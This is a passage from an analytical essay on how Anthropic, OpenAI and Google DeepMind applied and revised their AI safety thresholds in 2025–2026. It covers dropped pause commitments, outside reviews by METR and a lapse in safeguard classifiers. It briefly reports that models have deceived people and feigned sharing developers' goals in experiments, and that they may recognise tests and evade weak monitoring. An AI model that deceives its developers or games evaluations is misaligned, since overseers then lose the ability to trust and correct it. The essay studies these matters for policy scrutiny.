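That reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have met the old standard. Karnofsky recalls that people at the company disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that version. The amendment adopted the less demanding interpretation.

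In March 2025, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its models were approaching ASL-3, so keeping the promise would soon have meant defining the tests for ASL-4. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the rating and the safeguards that came with it.

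Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August was only an early warning. The companies may have had similar evidence and worded their doubt differently, so comparing the three announcements that summer could easily have made Google's model seem the least dangerous even if it wasn't.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests are meant to rule out high risk, so passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

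Laboratory trials should provide better evidence, and Anthropic has supported an extensive one but describes the results as ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort, including a randomised trial.

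Because of this delay, a trial can show that a danger exists but can rarely show that the current model is safe. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the company releases a stronger model every three. When the results arrive, users have a model three releases newer than the one tested. If the tested model gave amateurs substantial help, the new one very probably does too, but a finding of no help is little reassurance about the new one.

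Anthropic added safeguards despite the ambiguous evidence, but the ambiguity undermined another purpose of the thresholds. The company had hoped that crossing one would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, which is hard to do with evidence that a model might or might not be dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough to prevent significant risk but late enough to convince the rest of the world.

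He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. Running the classifiers requires cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the commitment gave those teams a shared goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Activating a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who checked only whether ASL-3 was active would have missed the gap, so an if-then commitment needs tests of the safeguards as well as the model.

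Rulings on cybersecurity were no clearer, even though testers can see whether an attack works. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, again as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. Six months later, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. Its earlier policies had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but the company removed that listing in February 2026. It gave no explanation, though GovAI suggests that it may have decided such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

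### Five changes to the AI research threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research more often than its thresholds for weapons.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without people no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more testing; a new threshold covers models that significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | The new threshold splits in two: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
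| February 2026 | One threshold replaces both: compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that AI's contribution does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing |

Models approached the entry-level researcher threshold first. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic's judgment relied partly on the kind of staff survey that METR later criticised.

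On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold and published a report on the model's sabotage risk. It had promised such a report for every clearly stronger model when it launched the previous one, Opus 4.5, because it was getting harder to show that a model had not crossed the threshold. The company was therefore already doing something close to what a crossing would have required.

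Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold. GovAI points out that the new wording resembles the higher of the two old thresholds, and that Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case. It looks as if Anthropic moved the threshold just as a model reached it. A more innocent explanation is that Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and the new risk reports can cover much of the same ground. But if those reports are thin, outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to the old commitment.

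Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and people still supervised the work. Claude could also lead a quarter of the work without being able to do everything a junior researcher does. But the increase suggests that by the summer, Anthropic would have found it much harder to rule out that Claude had reached the old threshold.

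The April clarification greatly affected when the threshold would be met, although Anthropic said it did not significantly change the policy's substance. Staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which suggests that Anthropic would have met the threshold well before November if doubling researchers' productivity had been enough.

An invented case illustrates the July change. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the speed of AI progress, but AI tools doubled it, so the speed stayed the same. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case the chip shortage might keep offsetting the help from AI. People could still be losing their understanding of research that AI increasingly does, and the threshold would not detect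 that.

Anthropic says in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Was the promise to pause ever binding?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, implying that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026 and firmly committed the company to delay only in certain competitive situations.

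Anthropic also argued that some of the old requirements were impossible for one company to meet. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing protection from state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it about as severely.

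If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable rulings, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

The consequences of declaring a crossing can affect how much evidence a company needs to declare one. Suppose a company declares a crossing only when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If a false alarm would be a quarter as bad as missing a real danger, the company should declare a crossing when the probability of danger is above 20%. If a false alarm would be four times as bad, because the company would have to pause, the probability must be above 80%. The same inconclusive evidence could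 therefore justify adding classifiers but not declaring a crossing that leads to a pause.

Critics answer that if Anthropic could rewrite the policy as soon as it became inconvenient, the policy was never a commitment. They think the pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. Some say employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause.

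Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Earlier versions of the policy support him only partly. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The original promise was therefore much firmer than the one Anthropic abandoned in 2026.

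The argument about honesty doesn't necessarily favour dropping the pause. If an expensive consequence makes a company reluctant to declare that its model has crossed a threshold, an outside judge could decide instead. Anthropic kept that decision for itself and removed most of the consequence. An outside judge would have needed far more access than any had at the time, and Karnofsky would still object that pausing alone is a bad idea. But his account is good evidence that a company should not be the only judge of a threshold that could stop its business.

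Critics also object to treating the lack of political support for a slowdown as something Anthropic can only adapt to. They argue that if the company believes it cannot make AI safe without regulation, it should say so loudly and campaign for a coordinated pause. GovAI likewise thinks Anthropic is doing less to get stronger rules than its own reasoning implies it should.

GovAI's overall verdict on the new policy is mixed. Its two researchers reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would attract much less attention.

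They became more positive after studying the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind its competitors, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down the risk it was adding. They thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep one the company would not honour. They also valued the new risk reports, especially because these cover models Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company had not weakened any existing safeguard. They remain worried that Anthropic still largely grades itself, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

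Another proposal, for "retroactive" if-then commitments, would stop companies from adjusting their thresholds as models improve. Developers would follow the commitments they would have written several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to stop if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals, and models have since done both in experiments. Nobody has agreed on adequate safeguards, so under the proposal companies should pause until safety researchers do.

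Imagining a promise from 2020 is a useful way to notice how far people's standards have shifted. It is a flawed test, however, because whoever imagines the promise already knows what AI has done since, just as someone who chooses one of twenty thresholds afterwards already knows the results. Promises that companies really made would be fairer, because their dates and wording are fixed. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a reason for stronger safeguards. But following that policy today would also mean keeping a threshold that Anthropic had adopted as a stopgap and later judged too low to require ASL-3.

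### What outside reviewers found

In its first risk report under version 3, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

The next report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the main claims in the argument, including that the models probably do not have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more likely kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such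 as models recognising tests more often than the company thinks.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

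This agreement is less reassuring than it seems. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it may not stay low as they improve. And if Anthropic's methods would probably miss a higher risk, a low estimate has not passed a severe test in Mayo's sense.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after hearing from the company.

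METR also depended on Anthropic when it assessed the AI research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR (2026) lists its main evidence as background knowledge about earlier models and information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. An outside opinion based on such evidence is useful for finding flaws in the company's reasoning but would probably not reveal a result the company had left out.

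### A threshold met by expectation

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, so its AI research threshold had not been met. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR had called a crossing by July plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not happened.

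The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so the measurement is too rough to show whether the company is just above or just below the threshold. In Anthropic's example, where normal growth is ninefold and doubled growth is 81-fold, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold growth (9^1.97). METR's range for October, which Mowshowitz gives as about 1.3 to 3, corresponds to growth of about 17-fold to 729-fold.

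Anthropic made the announcement in the documents for its stock market flotation. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

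Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the new model's abilities and risks, is dated one day before that declaration. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing all the company's researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold. This assessment is compatible with the declaration because the policy also counts expected acceleration.

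Careless wording can change whether a null prediction holds. "Anthropic will not meet its AI research threshold in 2026" failed on 10 November, but "No Anthropic model will meet the AI research threshold in 2026" could still hold, even though both refer to the same policy and the same company's rulings.

A company that counts expected acceleration can act sooner than one that waits for benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

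Some sceptics suspect Anthropic of advertising. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, points out that a prospectus has a promotional purpose as well as a legal one, and that a company may benefit from appearing close to self-improving AI. But investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has reason to be careful. METR's estimates also make the declaration believable.

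Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing ambitious security research, keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats, testing its models' behaviour systematically, and becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It must also report on this work and submit the report to outside review. The company had already done some of this work. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the jailbreak goal, at least for biological weapons, on 6 October, nearly three months early.

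Anthropic began a pause in general releases later that month, which the declaration did not by itself require. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once its conclusions no longer had unreasonable consequences. The November declaration is some evidence that he was right, since the company declared the threshold crossed without waiting for a model that clearly met it. Under the old policy, the same announcement would probably have required much stronger security before Anthropic could continue. However, the declaration mostly committed the company to work it had already planned.

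The policy may soon change again. IT之家 reports that Anthropic was considering a revision to ensure that people remain in charge of developing frontier models. In its filing of 2 November, the company said it did not intend to let Claude design and improve such models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.
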